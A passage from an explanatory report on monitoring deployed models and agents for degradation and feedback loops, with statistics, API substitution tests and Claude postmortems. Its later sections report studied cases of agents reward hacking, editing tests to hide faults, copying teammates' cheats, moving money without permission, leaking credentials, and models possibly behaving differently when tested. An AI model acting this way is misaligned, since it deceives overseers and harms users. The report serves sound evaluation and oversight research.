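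Si proposes keeping the pooled data but weighting them differently for each version. If half of all users are in the test group, but 80 per cent of the records for a certain kind of video come from that group, the platform gives those records a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 when it trains the new version's model and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 when it trains the old one's. If the platform estimates these shares correctly, the weights restore the data each version would have produced. Si tested the method in simulations, and Brennan and colleagues doubt that the shares are easy to estimate in practice. The platform could also switch all users back and forth between versions, but a recommendation made one week can lead to a purchase the next, and demand changes with the weather and the economy.

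For monitoring, the safest comparison is with a frozen model, because it never learns from the other group. But even a frozen recommender can be contaminated if its inputs include shared statistics, such as a video's like count, which the current model's recommendations affect.

### Smaller doses of randomness

Instead of replacing an output, an operator can change it slightly. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, add a little random noise to each prediction and check whether later predictions depend on it. Since the noise is unrelated to everything else, it can affect tomorrow's predictions only through feedback. The operator regresses tomorrow's predictions on today's noise, and the slope gives the strength of the loop. Its standard error is

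s / (σ·√n)

where s is the natural variation in tomorrow's predictions, σ is the size of the noise and n is the number of cases. With s = 0.5, σ = 0.1 and n = 100,000, the standard error is 0.016, so the operator would usually detect a slope of 0.05. If these are log-odds, the scale on which many classifiers work, typical noise would move a prediction of 20 per cent to about 18.4 or 21.6 per cent. That is a much gentler intervention than a coin flip.

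Wager and colleagues used a classifier in use at a search engine to test a version of the method that allows for curved and sudden responses. They added artificial feedback to real records, using about six rules. The method recovered the general shape of the feedback, although the rules did not fit the method's assumptions. They wanted an early warning of feedback because engineers were about to connect the classifier to other predictive systems, and nobody could list every path by which feedback might return.

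*Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) notes that adding more noise measures feedback more precisely but makes the published predictions worse. Adding less noise to each prediction does not necessarily reduce the total harm for a given precision. Noise with standard deviation σ, added to n predictions, adds nσ² to the total squared error, and the precision depends on the same product. If harm grows with the square of the error, a tenth of the noise requires a hundred times as many cases and does the same total harm. If harm grows in direct proportion to the error, many small errors do more total harm than a few large ones. Less noise per prediction is clearly better only where slight errors do almost no harm.

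Many services act when a score passes a cut-off, so adding slight noise to the scores changes the decision only for people close to the cut-off. In a hospital that uses risk scores to choose patients for follow-up, the choice was nearly even for these patients, so leaving it to chance does them relatively little harm. However, the trial measures the effect of follow-up only for them. The hospital could not learn from it whether follow-up still works for patients at the highest risk, because their scores are too far above the cut-off for the noise to change their care.

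## Repeated tests of language models on fixed inputs

Most users of commercial language models can't randomise a model's outputs because they don't control the system, but they can send it the same questions repeatedly. If the questions stay fixed and each one starts a new conversation, users' behaviour cannot have changed the inputs, so a lasting shift in the answers points to a change in the deployed system. That system includes the model's weights, the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model), its settings, and the hardware and software that run it.

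The tester has to compare distributions of answers, because single answers vary by chance. A language model picks each token, a word or part of a word, at random according to probabilities it calculates, and a setting called the temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. At temperature zero it should always pick the most likely token. Even then the answers vary a little, because rounding errors depend on which other requests the server is processing. The tester also has to keep whatever the system can look up unchanged. If a chatbot searches the web, the same question may get a different answer a month later because the news has changed.

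### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In one test, the models had to judge whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, with an instruction to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2. The June version of GPT-4 did not follow the instruction to reason. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4, and it called 98.7 per cent of the numbers composite. (The paper prints 99.7, an addition error.) Half of the numbers were composite, so its accuracy was close to that of random guessing.

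Many readers concluded from the study that GPT-4 had become less capable. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected that it showed changed behaviour, not lost ability. A model acquires its abilities in a long, expensive first stage of training, which developers do not repeat. They then adjust its behaviour through cheaper fine-tuning, which can bring out an ability or suppress it. The first version of the study tested primality only on prime numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version "composite". In their view, neither version could do the task, and only the habitual guess had changed. The coding test was similarly flawed. It checked whether the output ran as delivered, not whether the code was correct, so the text that the June version had started to add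 around its code counted as a failure.

The figures of 84.0 and 51.1 per cent come from a revised version of the study, which used equal numbers of primes and composites. This partly answers the objection, because a model that always guessed "prime" would have scored 50 per cent. But the two teams chose different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random between 1,000 and 20,000, where more than half of all composites are even. GPT-4 could reject 16,450, for example, because it ends in 0. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes above 30. The March version could therefore do an easier task than Narayanan and Kapoor's. The June version, given the same prompt, did not do it, though it may still have had the ability. Without the instruction to reason, the March version scored only 59.6 per cent, so skipped reasoning could account for about three quarters of the drop.

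A tester can check whether a model has lost an ability or only changed its behaviour by asking the same questions with several prompts. A lost ability should lower the score under all of them, whereas changed behaviour may lower it only under some. Either is a failure for a business whose software depends on one prompt. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general. A tester who compares only two dates also learns little about how a change progressed. *ChatLog* (2023) recorded ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks, some monthly and some daily, and Chen and colleagues report that most of the shifts it found were below 5 per cent.

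### Testing whether an API still serves the same model

OpenAI had labelled the March and June versions, so everyone knew that they differed. More often, a company pays for a named model through an API, an interface that lets its software send requests, and cannot see what answers them. The provider may have switched to a cheaper model or quantised the original, which means storing its weights less precisely to save computing. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, ask whether the API's answers come from the same distribution as those of a trusted copy, or of the same API at an earlier date. Their statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token:

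MMD = (average matches within the reference sample) + (average matches within the API sample) − 2 × (average matches between the samples)

Suppose two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two API answers at 14, and a reference answer and an API answer at 11. The statistic is 12 + 14 − 2 × 11 = 4. If one model produced both samples, the three averages would be equal apart from chance, and the statistic would be near zero. To estimate how large the statistic could get by chance, the tester repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two samples and recalculates it.

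Some APIs also return the log probabilities of the likeliest next tokens, which contain more information than the chosen token alone. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", request one token of output, and repeat this ten times. Their statistic is

S = average over tokens of |mean log probability now − mean log probability before|

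and they again use shuffling to judge its size. Only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. (An endpoint is one model at one provider.)

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes without log probabilities by searching for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are tied as the most likely output. The odds between two tokens are e^(d/T), where d is the difference between the scores the model gives them and T is the temperature. Near temperature zero, even a tiny change in d therefore makes one of the tied tokens much more likely than the other. If an update moves d from 0 to 0.02, the first token's probability at a temperature of 1 rises from 50 to 50.5 per cent, which would take a great many queries to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it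 rises to 88 per cent.

The method stores 50 answers to each of five border inputs and collects three new answers to each at every check. If an unchanged model is equally likely to give either of two answers to an input, its three new answers will all match a quarter of the time, so relying on one input would cause frequent false alarms. All five inputs would each get three matching answers by chance only about once in a thousand checks.

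An auditor who suspects model substitution wants a test that ignores harmless adjustments. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates the share of answers that come from a different model. Its method flagged 8 per cent of cases in which the only change was a slight one in temperature, barely more than its false-alarm rate. But it flagged 61 per cent of changes in reasoning effort, the amount of reasoning a model does before it answers. Users may well want to know about these changes, since less reasoning can make answers worse.

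| Test | Queries per check | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching tokens (Gao and colleagues) | 250, up to 50 tokens each | 77.4% (median) | 5% |
| Log probabilities (Chauvin and colleagues, 2025) | 10, one token each | AUC 0.915 | Depend on the threshold |
| Border inputs (Chauvin and colleagues, 2026) | 15, one token each | AUC 0.90 | Depend on the threshold |
| Share of substituted answers (*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*) | 80 | 78% of swapped models | Just under 8% |

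The AUC is the probability that the statistic is larger for a changed model than for an unchanged one, so it reflects both false alarms and missed changes without fixing a rate for either. The rows are not directly comparable because the studies tested different changes. Gao and colleagues tried to detect quantisation and watermarks (hidden statistical patterns in the text), and their test was much worse at detecting a 16-bit copy, the mildest quantisation they tried. The log-probability study included changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning. On that study's models, the matching-token test had an AUC of 0.670, and hourly checks with it would have cost $146 a year, compared with $0.14 for log probabilities.

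*DiFR* (2025) describes a rank-based test for users who have a local copy of the model. For each prompt, the test compares one answer from the API with typically 100 from the local copy. If the two models are the same, the API's answer is equally likely to take any rank among the local ones. For agents, *AgentProv* (2026) applies the MMD to the tools that a service chooses in fixed situations. With the similarity measure used in that paper, the MMD depends only on how often the service picks each tool.

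### Changes found at real providers

Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at which nine companies offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. They flagged 11, while fewer than one would be expected by chance at the false-alarm rate they had set. A flagged model is not necessarily worse, since the size of the discrepancy explained only about 39 per cent of the variation in accuracy differences on coding tasks. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers also choose their own temperatures and default system prompts, usually without documenting them, and that a comparison with a single reference copy does not distinguish these choices from substitution.

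At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, hourly tests would produce about 438 false alarms a year on every unchanged endpoint. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats monitoring as change-point detection, the problem that the CUSUM chart addresses. The log-probability team monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and reported a change only if S rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and passed a fixed minimum. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. None of the four providers they contacted gave details, so the number of false alarms is unknown. One alarm probably reflected a superficial change in how the provider converted tokens into text.

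Daily checks of 53 endpoints with border inputs found eight lasting changes in 23 days. A public changelog confirms one of them, in which Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter one. Neither method shows whether a change did harm. The log-probability team suggests using its method as an inexpensive first check, followed by a fuller investigation if it detects a change.

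### How much a score varies by chance

Testers need tasks with known right answers to tell whether a changed system is worse. If an agent passes 70 per cent of 500 coding tasks, its pass rate has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 points. The difference between pass rates on two independent days has a standard error of about 3 points, so a fall from 70 to 66 per cent could easily be chance.

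Repeating the same tasks helps because a hard task is hard on both days. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, show that if accuracy has not changed, the standard error of the difference is

√(flip rate / number of tasks)

where the flip rate is the share of tasks that the system passes in one run and fails in the other. If 10 per cent flip, the standard error is 1.4 points, as small as two independent samples of about 2,100 tasks would give. The gain depends on the tasks. If the agent had exactly a 70 per cent chance of passing every one, 42 per cent would flip and pairing would gain nothing.

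Pooling several days reduces the error further:

| Comparison, with 500 tasks a day | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|
| Two days, different tasks | 2.9 points |
| Two days, same tasks, 10% flips | 1.4 points |
| Two weeks, different tasks every day | 1.1 points |
| Two weeks, same tasks, 10% flips | 0.5 points |

Pooling results over several days delays detection and dilutes the effect of short faults. A fault that lowers the pass rate by 4 points for two days lowers the week's average by only 1.1 points.

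Kübler and colleagues use a version of McNemar's 1947 test, which considers only the tasks whose result changed between the two days. Suppose 50 of the 500 tasks changed, 32 from pass to fail and 18 from fail to pass. If the system is no worse, both directions are equally likely, and 32 or more of the 50 would change from pass to fail about 3 per cent of the time by chance. The pass rate has fallen by 2.8 points, which an analyst who treated the two days as independent would calculate as less than one standard error and probably dismiss.

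Rerunning the same model at temperature zero on about 25,000 benchmark questions flipped 1.3 per cent of results, and changing the hardware or serving software flipped 2.4 to 2.8 per cent. On about 20,000 questions, the test detected a 0.3-point fall in accuracy (p = 0.025) when a large Llama model ran part of its calculations at lower precision. The full procedure raises an alarm if any of three variants of the test is significant at 5 per cent, so its false-alarm rate could in theory reach 15 per cent. The flip rate alone is a poor sign of degradation. One quantised model flipped 8.7 per cent of results without losing accuracy, while another version of the same model flipped 9.0 per cent and lost 0.8 points.

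### Public trackers of coding agents

A few independent trackers publish results from repeated tests of coding agents, models that use surrounding software to write and run code. Cost limits what these trackers can do. DailyBench, mentioned in the log-probability paper, tested five language models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

*We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) describes LiveNerf, a tracker that began about two and a half days after Anthropic released its model Opus 5.5. NinjaHawk first gave the model 2,336 questions, four times each. The model answered about 97 per cent of them either always right or always wrong, and such questions reveal little about small changes. The tracker runs the same 78 others every day through a fixed version of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Accuracy was 58.4 per cent in the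 first ten days, 59.2 in the next ten and 57.1 in the ten after that.

Each change had a standard error of 1.8 points, so neither was significant. A test this precise has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of about 5 points, and could easily miss a smaller one. But the panel consists of borderline questions, which magnify a decline. If the model's answers to the other questions stayed the same, a fall of 5 points on the panel would be a fall of less than 0.2 points across all 2,336 questions. Kübler and colleagues also recommend dropping uninformative questions. They removed nearly half of the 12,032 questions in a benchmark and kept more than 85 per cent of the flips.

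*Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes a tracker that runs 50 software tasks a day. With 50 tasks, a change must be at least about 14 points to be significant. That threshold falls to 4.8 points with 350 tasks and 2.3 with 1,400. According to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, the tracker always uses the latest release of Claude Code, so a lower score could come from the model or the tool. LiveNerf keeps the Claude Code version fixed, which removes that ambiguity but would miss a fault introduced by a new release. Developers' own tests can also miss faults. When users complained about Claude Code in spring 2026, Anthropic's internal evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems.

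### What fixed inputs miss

A test set becomes less useful as models improve and users' work changes. LiveNerf's 78-question panel is informative because its questions are neither easy nor impossible for Opus 5.5, but a stronger model might answer nearly all of them correctly. A new panel restores sensitivity, but testers can't compare its scores with earlier ones unless they run both panels for a while.

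Questions can also leak into training data. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) lists this contamination and wrong reference answers among the recurring problems of coding benchmarks, and notes that OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, eighteen months after releasing it. A leak can hide degradation. If an updated model has learned the answers to 20 tasks that its predecessor failed, its pass rate on a 500-task benchmark rises by 4 points, which would cancel a real fall of the same size. Keeping the questions off the internet only partly prevents leaks, because every test sends them to the provider.

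*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could also detect benchmark queries and answer them with the advertised model, or mix outputs from two models at random. If only one answer in ten comes from the substitute, the difference in the averages is a tenth as large as under full substitution, and the tester needs roughly a hundred times as many queries to detect it. An hourly request consisting of the letter "x" is easy to spot, though the log-probability team argue that treating it differently would risk visible inconsistencies elsewhere and damage to the provider's reputation.

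A model might recognise a test without its provider's help, because exam questions differ from most users' requests. If it then answered more carefully than usual, its scores could stay steady while its ordinary answers got worse. Test questions taken from real requests are harder to recognise, but the same request repeated every day may still stand out.

Tests on fixed inputs cannot show changes caused by the feedback loop. In the streaming example, the current model fell further behind the launch model on today's traffic than in the holdout. A test set frozen at launch resembles the holdout, so it could understate how much worse the model has become for current users. If developers retrain a model on records that its own outputs have distorted, its score on the fixed set may fall, but they can't tell the cause from the score. And if users change how they write prompts because of earlier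 answers, or an agent reads files that it wrote last week, the real inputs change while the test set stays the same. Observing that kind of change requires an experiment in which the system's outputs return to it as inputs.

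## Experiments that place language models and agents in a loop

A language model's outputs can return to it as inputs in several ways. Its earlier answers stay in the context window, the text it reads before it produces the next one. Many agents also write notes that they load in later sessions, and agents in a team read one another's files. None of this changes the model's weights. If a model with fixed weights behaves differently once its outputs return, but not in an otherwise identical run where they don't, then the loop alone caused the change.

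### Feedback within a single task

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how the work is scored. The term usually refers to training, in which rewards change a model's weights. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Alexander Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes a form that occurs without changing the weights. A model that receives feedback on its earlier outputs can do better on its stated objective while causing harm that the objective doesn't account for.

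"Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking" distinguishes two processes. In output refinement, the model repeatedly revises the same kind of output. In one experiment, a model rewrote its tweets to attract more engagement, and the tweets became more toxic. In policy refinement, the model changes how it goes about a task. If an agent paying an invoice gets an error for insufficient funds, it may move money from another account without permission. Tests on static data miss both processes. A test that asks for a single tweet measures only the first draft, and a test that supplies a well-funded account never produces the error. The readers in the tweet experiment were simulated, so it doesn't show how real people would have responded to the tweets.

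*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Jane Pan and colleagues, 2024) compared the scores from a similar loop with human ratings. One model with fixed weights, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, was both author and judge of 23 college application essays over five rounds of revision. Three people rated each version without seeing the earlier ones. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human ratings, which fell in the last round. Scores from an "offline" copy of the judge, which saw one essay at a time and had no influence on the revisions, stayed close to the human ratings. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings was not statistically significant when the author and the judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds, and it was smaller with GPT-4. A company whose evaluator takes part in the loop could therefore record steady improvement while quality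 stagnates.

Feedback can also be wrong. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) swapped the expected answers of two tests in each of 184 programming problems. Models could revise their programs over several turns, seeing one failed test each time. All six models, with weights fixed during the experiment, did worse on hidden, correct tests as they revised. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got steadily worse, although it kept improving on a larger problem set whose tests were all correct. For most models, the most common error was to reinterpret the problem so that the wrong test seemed right. Training on such cases helped. Over eight turns, one small model's success rate fell from 47.0 to 41.4 per cent without this training and rose by 2.8 points with it.

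A decline over a long run need not come from feedback, since models also tend to do worse as the context gets longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separated the two causes. The models, again with fixed weights, looked up numbers in a list and kept a running total. The researchers scored each addition against the model's own previous total, so that one mistake did not count again on every later turn. They then replaced the model's past answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which is the effect of length. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of errors in the history rose.

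Suppose that accuracy is 98 per cent on the first turn, and that at turn 100 it is 88 per cent with an error-free history and 70 per cent with the model's usual errors in the history. Length then accounts for 10 points of the decline, and the earlier errors account for 18. Larger models were still affected by their earlier errors, but models that reason before they answer largely were not, so this effect may matter less for today's agents.

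### Agents that read their own notes

Memory lets an agent's outputs in one task shape its inputs in later tasks. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, ran an email assistant on 1,867 messages from one mailbox at the energy company Enron. The running total of violations, such as leaks of private information, climbed over time, but it also climbed for a copy of the assistant with no memory, because the emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive. A chart of violations alone would have combined the effect of this environment change with any effect of memory.

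They therefore saved the memory after every 200 interactions and tested each saved copy with the same 40 requests, without letting the agent store them. They also gave these requests to the same model with no memory. They counted a violation as memory-induced if the answer was unsafe with memory and safe without it, and if the unsafe content could have come only from what the agent had retrieved. In two synthetic office settings, the rate of memory-induced violations rose to between 30 and 50 per cent for memory designs that search widely through old material. It often stayed between 10 and 20 per cent for a design that keeps only recent items. Most of the upward trend remained when they shuffled the interactions.

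These rates overstate the risk in ordinary use, because the researchers picked requests on which at least one design had failed in a pilot. The count also includes violations that memory caused without subtracting those it prevented. The agent's outputs could affect its later inputs only through memory, because the incoming emails did not depend on its replies.

Memory can mislead an agent even when every session that produced it was harmless. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave agents the legitimate task of repairing outdated tests for correct code and had them keep notes. After ten sessions, the agents received coding problems whose tests contradicted the specification, so they could pass the tests only by cheating. The model versions stayed fixed, and only the notes carried over.

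| Model | Cheating without notes | Increase with notes |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 28–30% | 4 points |
| Sonnet 5 | 28–30% | 16 points |
| Opus 4.7 | 28–30% | 19 points |
| Opus 4.8 | 29% | 45 points |
| Fable 5 | 18% | 1 point |

Much of the harm came from the way agents wrote their notes. In a related experiment, the code was broken and the test caught the fault. Sonnet 5 changed the test to hide the fault in 82 per cent of episodes when it had its own notes, compared with 1 per cent when it had raw transcripts of the same sessions and 3 per cent when it had no memory. A note to update failing tests leaves out the condition that made the repair right, which is that the test was outdated.

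Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, look for the faulty step by asking an agent the same questions under three conditions: with its normal memory, with an ideal search of its own notes, and with the relevant passages of the original history. If it answers 50, 70 and 90 per cent correctly, poor searching accounts for 20 points, poor note-taking for another 20, and poor use of the evidence for the last 10. They treat such results as a guide to the likely fault, not as an exact division of causes.

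Over 50 sessions with fixed weights, a simple system that stored its whole history lost 37 points of accuracy on facts that were still in the store, because similar entries crowded them out of the search results. The loss was the same with a weaker and a stronger GPT model. The researchers also replaced the model partway through some runs and compared them with paired runs that kept the old one. In systems that repeatedly rewrote their memories, the effect of the replacement ranged from a 64-point increase in the share of stored facts lost to a 21-point decrease. Systems that stored the raw history lost nothing from the replacement.

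Whether such a decline is degradation depends on where the operator draws the system's boundary, as it did for the plant with the sticking valve. The agent has got worse if the notes are part of it, though its model has not, but if the notes are inputs, the loop has changed the inputs. In either case, the operator should repair the notes or the search before considering a new model. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a different case, in which researchers continually update the model on harmless feedback from simulated users. Because this changes the model's weights, clearing the memory would not undo the damage.

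### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Sumer Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. All used released models with fixed weights, and most used GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test was wrong. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. An honest agent therefore failed the test or reported it, while a cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

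In some experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, with labels showing which the system had accepted. Vaid often planted the record and changed one feature at a time, which makes each feature's effect clear.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
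| An accepted cheat, with a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

These figures come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The accepted cheat could have influenced agents by suggesting that cheating was permitted or by showing them how to do it. The large effect of the labels supports the first explanation, but many agents also copied rejected cheats, which supports the second. Even without a planted cheat, 33 per cent of agents in new teams with an empty record cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. Models also differed, with Claude Opus 5.5 reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

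Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw its six neighbours' latest code, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12 per cent. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. This comparison is weaker evidence than the planted records because, apart from planting the cheater, Vaid did not choose which agents had cheating neighbours.

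A monitor that tests agents one at a time would measure a 7 per cent cheating rate for this model and badly underestimate the rate in a team. Suppose 16 agents each have an independent 7 per cent chance of cheating in the first round. The chance that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or 69 per cent. If the system accepts the cheat and everyone sees it, 94 per cent cheat in the next round. The expected share of cheats in that round is about 66 per cent for the team of 16 and 27 per cent for a team of four. Agents given the same problem would probably tend to cheat together, which would make these figures somewhat lower, but still far above 7 per cent.

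Scoring each agent separately can also lead to a wrong diagnosis. If dozens of agents start to cheat in the same hour, the operator may suspect that the provider has changed the model. Rerunning the same tasks with an empty record would test this, because a return to a cheating rate of about 7 per cent would suggest that the model is unchanged. The operator also needs a log of what each agent had read. Teammates' results are also not independent. If 1,600 agents work in 100 teams and each team either cheats as a whole or not at all, the data contain only 100 independent observations. An estimated cheating rate of 66 per cent then has a standard error of 4.7 percentage points, whereas treating all 1,600 agents as independent would give 1.2.

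Cheating has also spread without a planted example. The technology site tbreak reports on a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures and shared a library of results. After one agent found a hole in the proof checker, fake solutions spread to all the remaining open problems in 27 minutes, while other agents audited the fakes and filed complaints. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson similarly concludes from real incidents that safety properties of single agents often do not carry over to groups.

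### Change per cycle and runs with the feedback cut

The simplest measure of a loop is the change per cycle, which is how far the system's behaviour moves each time its outputs return as inputs. A few cycles can predict later ones poorly. *Drift No More?* (2025) measured at each turn how far models had moved from a reference that kept to the user's goal, and found that the gap levelled off. If each turn adds 0.1 to the gap and the model corrects a fifth of the gap left from the previous turn, the gap is 0.1 after the first turn and settles at 0.5. Extending the first turn's change in a straight line would predict a gap of 2.0 after twenty turns.

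In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), an agent that accumulated memory stayed safe for many rounds and then suddenly became unsafe at round 60, so a test of fewer than 60 rounds would have missed the change. *Agent Drift* (2026) gives figures for accelerating drift, but they are projections from a simulation framework, not measurements of running agents.

A comparison with a run whose feedback the researchers have cut is stronger evidence. It plays the same role as a holdout but costs less, because an operator can copy an agent's memory and run the same request with and without it. But cutting the feedback usually changes something else as well:

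| Experiment | How the researchers cut the feedback | What else the cut changed |
|---|---|---|
| Jane Pan and colleagues | A judge that saw one essay at a time | The judge had less text to read |
| Sinha and colleagues | A flawless history of the same length | Correct answers replaced the model's own |
| Al-Tawaha and colleagues | No memory | The agent also lost useful information |
| Liang and colleagues | No notes | The agent had less text to read |
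| Vaid | An empty record, or one with only honest work | The agent saw no working way to pass the test |

In a second experiment, Al-Tawaha and colleagues gave coding agents a stored note describing an unsafe routine, then added up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless conversation to the memory. In all seven combinations of model and platform, the agents exposed passwords and other credentials more often as the harmless material grew. Because the amount of text in memory can affect behavior, a comparison with an equally long but harmless memory is more informative than one with an empty memory.

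Some experiments have no such comparison. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had three models with fixed weights play ten games of Wordle in a row. The models remembered earlier games, and the answer was hidden in a file. In 20 runs per model, a model that had opened the file once almost always opened it again. Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive", but the model may just have learned where the file was. Giving a fresh model the file's location, without any record of cheating, would help distinguish these explanations.

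Loops can also improve performance, though an average can hide regressions. *Learning on the Job* (2026) studies agents that learn from deployment feedback with frozen weights. It compares each model with its own no-memory baseline and measures how often lessons persist and how often performance regresses.

### Simulated users and toy tasks

An operator can copy an agent but not its users, so researchers often have another language model play the user. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared such conversations with real ones. Models were more sycophantic (readier to flatter and agree) than human users but less sycophantic than simulated users. The direction of the feedback also differed. In simulated conversations, a more sycophantic model made the user more sycophantic (a coefficient of 0.057), but a more sycophantic user made the model less so (−0.084). These opposite signs dampen a change as it goes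 round the loop. In human conversations, attempts to build a personal relationship had two positive coefficients, 0.074 and 0.139, which reinforce a change. The reinforcement was weak, since their product is about 0.01, but a test with simulated users could still show the wrong direction of feedback.

Simulated users can sound like people without reacting like them. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), giving simulators examples of real users' messages made their wording more realistic for 11 of 12 models, but made their feedback more realistic for only 3 of 10. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a person setting up a voice assistant who accepted a Colombian voice, had problems with it, and only then asked for a Mexican one. The simulated user asked for the Mexican voice at once, which removed the product's effect on the user's preference. Errors also build up over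 several turns. The best simulator of coding users in *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) scored 53.2 for reproducing single replies and 44.9 for three in a row.

Simple tasks also limit the evidence. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) tested whether agents in a stock-trading game kept to the goal in their instructions, but acknowledged that the game was too simple to measure drift reliably in the strongest models of the time. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that most newer models resisted direct pressure to abandon their goal, but that many still drifted when conditioned on earlier context. The model's weights can be identical in both tests, so a good result under pressure is weak evidence of how the model will behave after a bad start.

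A small change of task can remove an effect. Vaid's networks worked on two programming problems with the same model, rules and planted cheater. Cheating spread on the first problem, but on the second all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

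## Records from deployed systems and their operators

When users complain that a model has got worse, the company has to find the cause in a live system that its own engineers keep changing, whereas researchers studying a feedback loop in a laboratory know the cause because they introduced it. Between spring 2025 and spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published accounts of five such company investigations. The accounts include dates, shares of traffic and causes that no outsider could have worked out. But companies tend to publish them after finding something to fix, so unexplained declines are probably under-represented, and outsiders cannot check the analysis against the logs.

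### Six changes that made Claude worse

Users complained about Anthropic's model Claude in August 2025 and again in March 2026. Each time, engineers eventually traced the complaints to three separate changes.

| Change | Introduced | First fixed or reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Nonsensical tokens made likely | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
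| Likeliest token sometimes dropped | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 to 12 September, depending on the model | 9–18 |
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Earlier reasoning deleted | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

The 2025 changes were faults in the software that runs the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that some requests to the Sonnet 4 model, at first 0.8 per cent, went to servers configured for much longer texts. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how the servers share load, which unintentionally misrouted more requests. The share reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got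 a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

The second fault occasionally produced a Thai word in the middle of an English answer, or an obvious syntax error in code. The third came from an old bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. A patch from December 2024 had hidden the bug. It surfaced when engineers removed the patch, believing they had solved the underlying problem.

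Anthropic acknowledges that its evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Another reason is probably that most requests were routed correctly. Anthropic doesn't say how much misrouting reduced success, but suppose it made a request 20 percentage points less likely to succeed. With 0.8 per cent of requests misrouted, the average success rate falls by 0.16 points, and in the worst hour it falls by 3.2. A daily run of the same 500 tasks, with a standard error of 1.4 points for the change between two days, would miss the first drop. It could detect the second only if the worst hour's conditions lasted all day. An evaluation that bypassed the faulty routing would show no drop.

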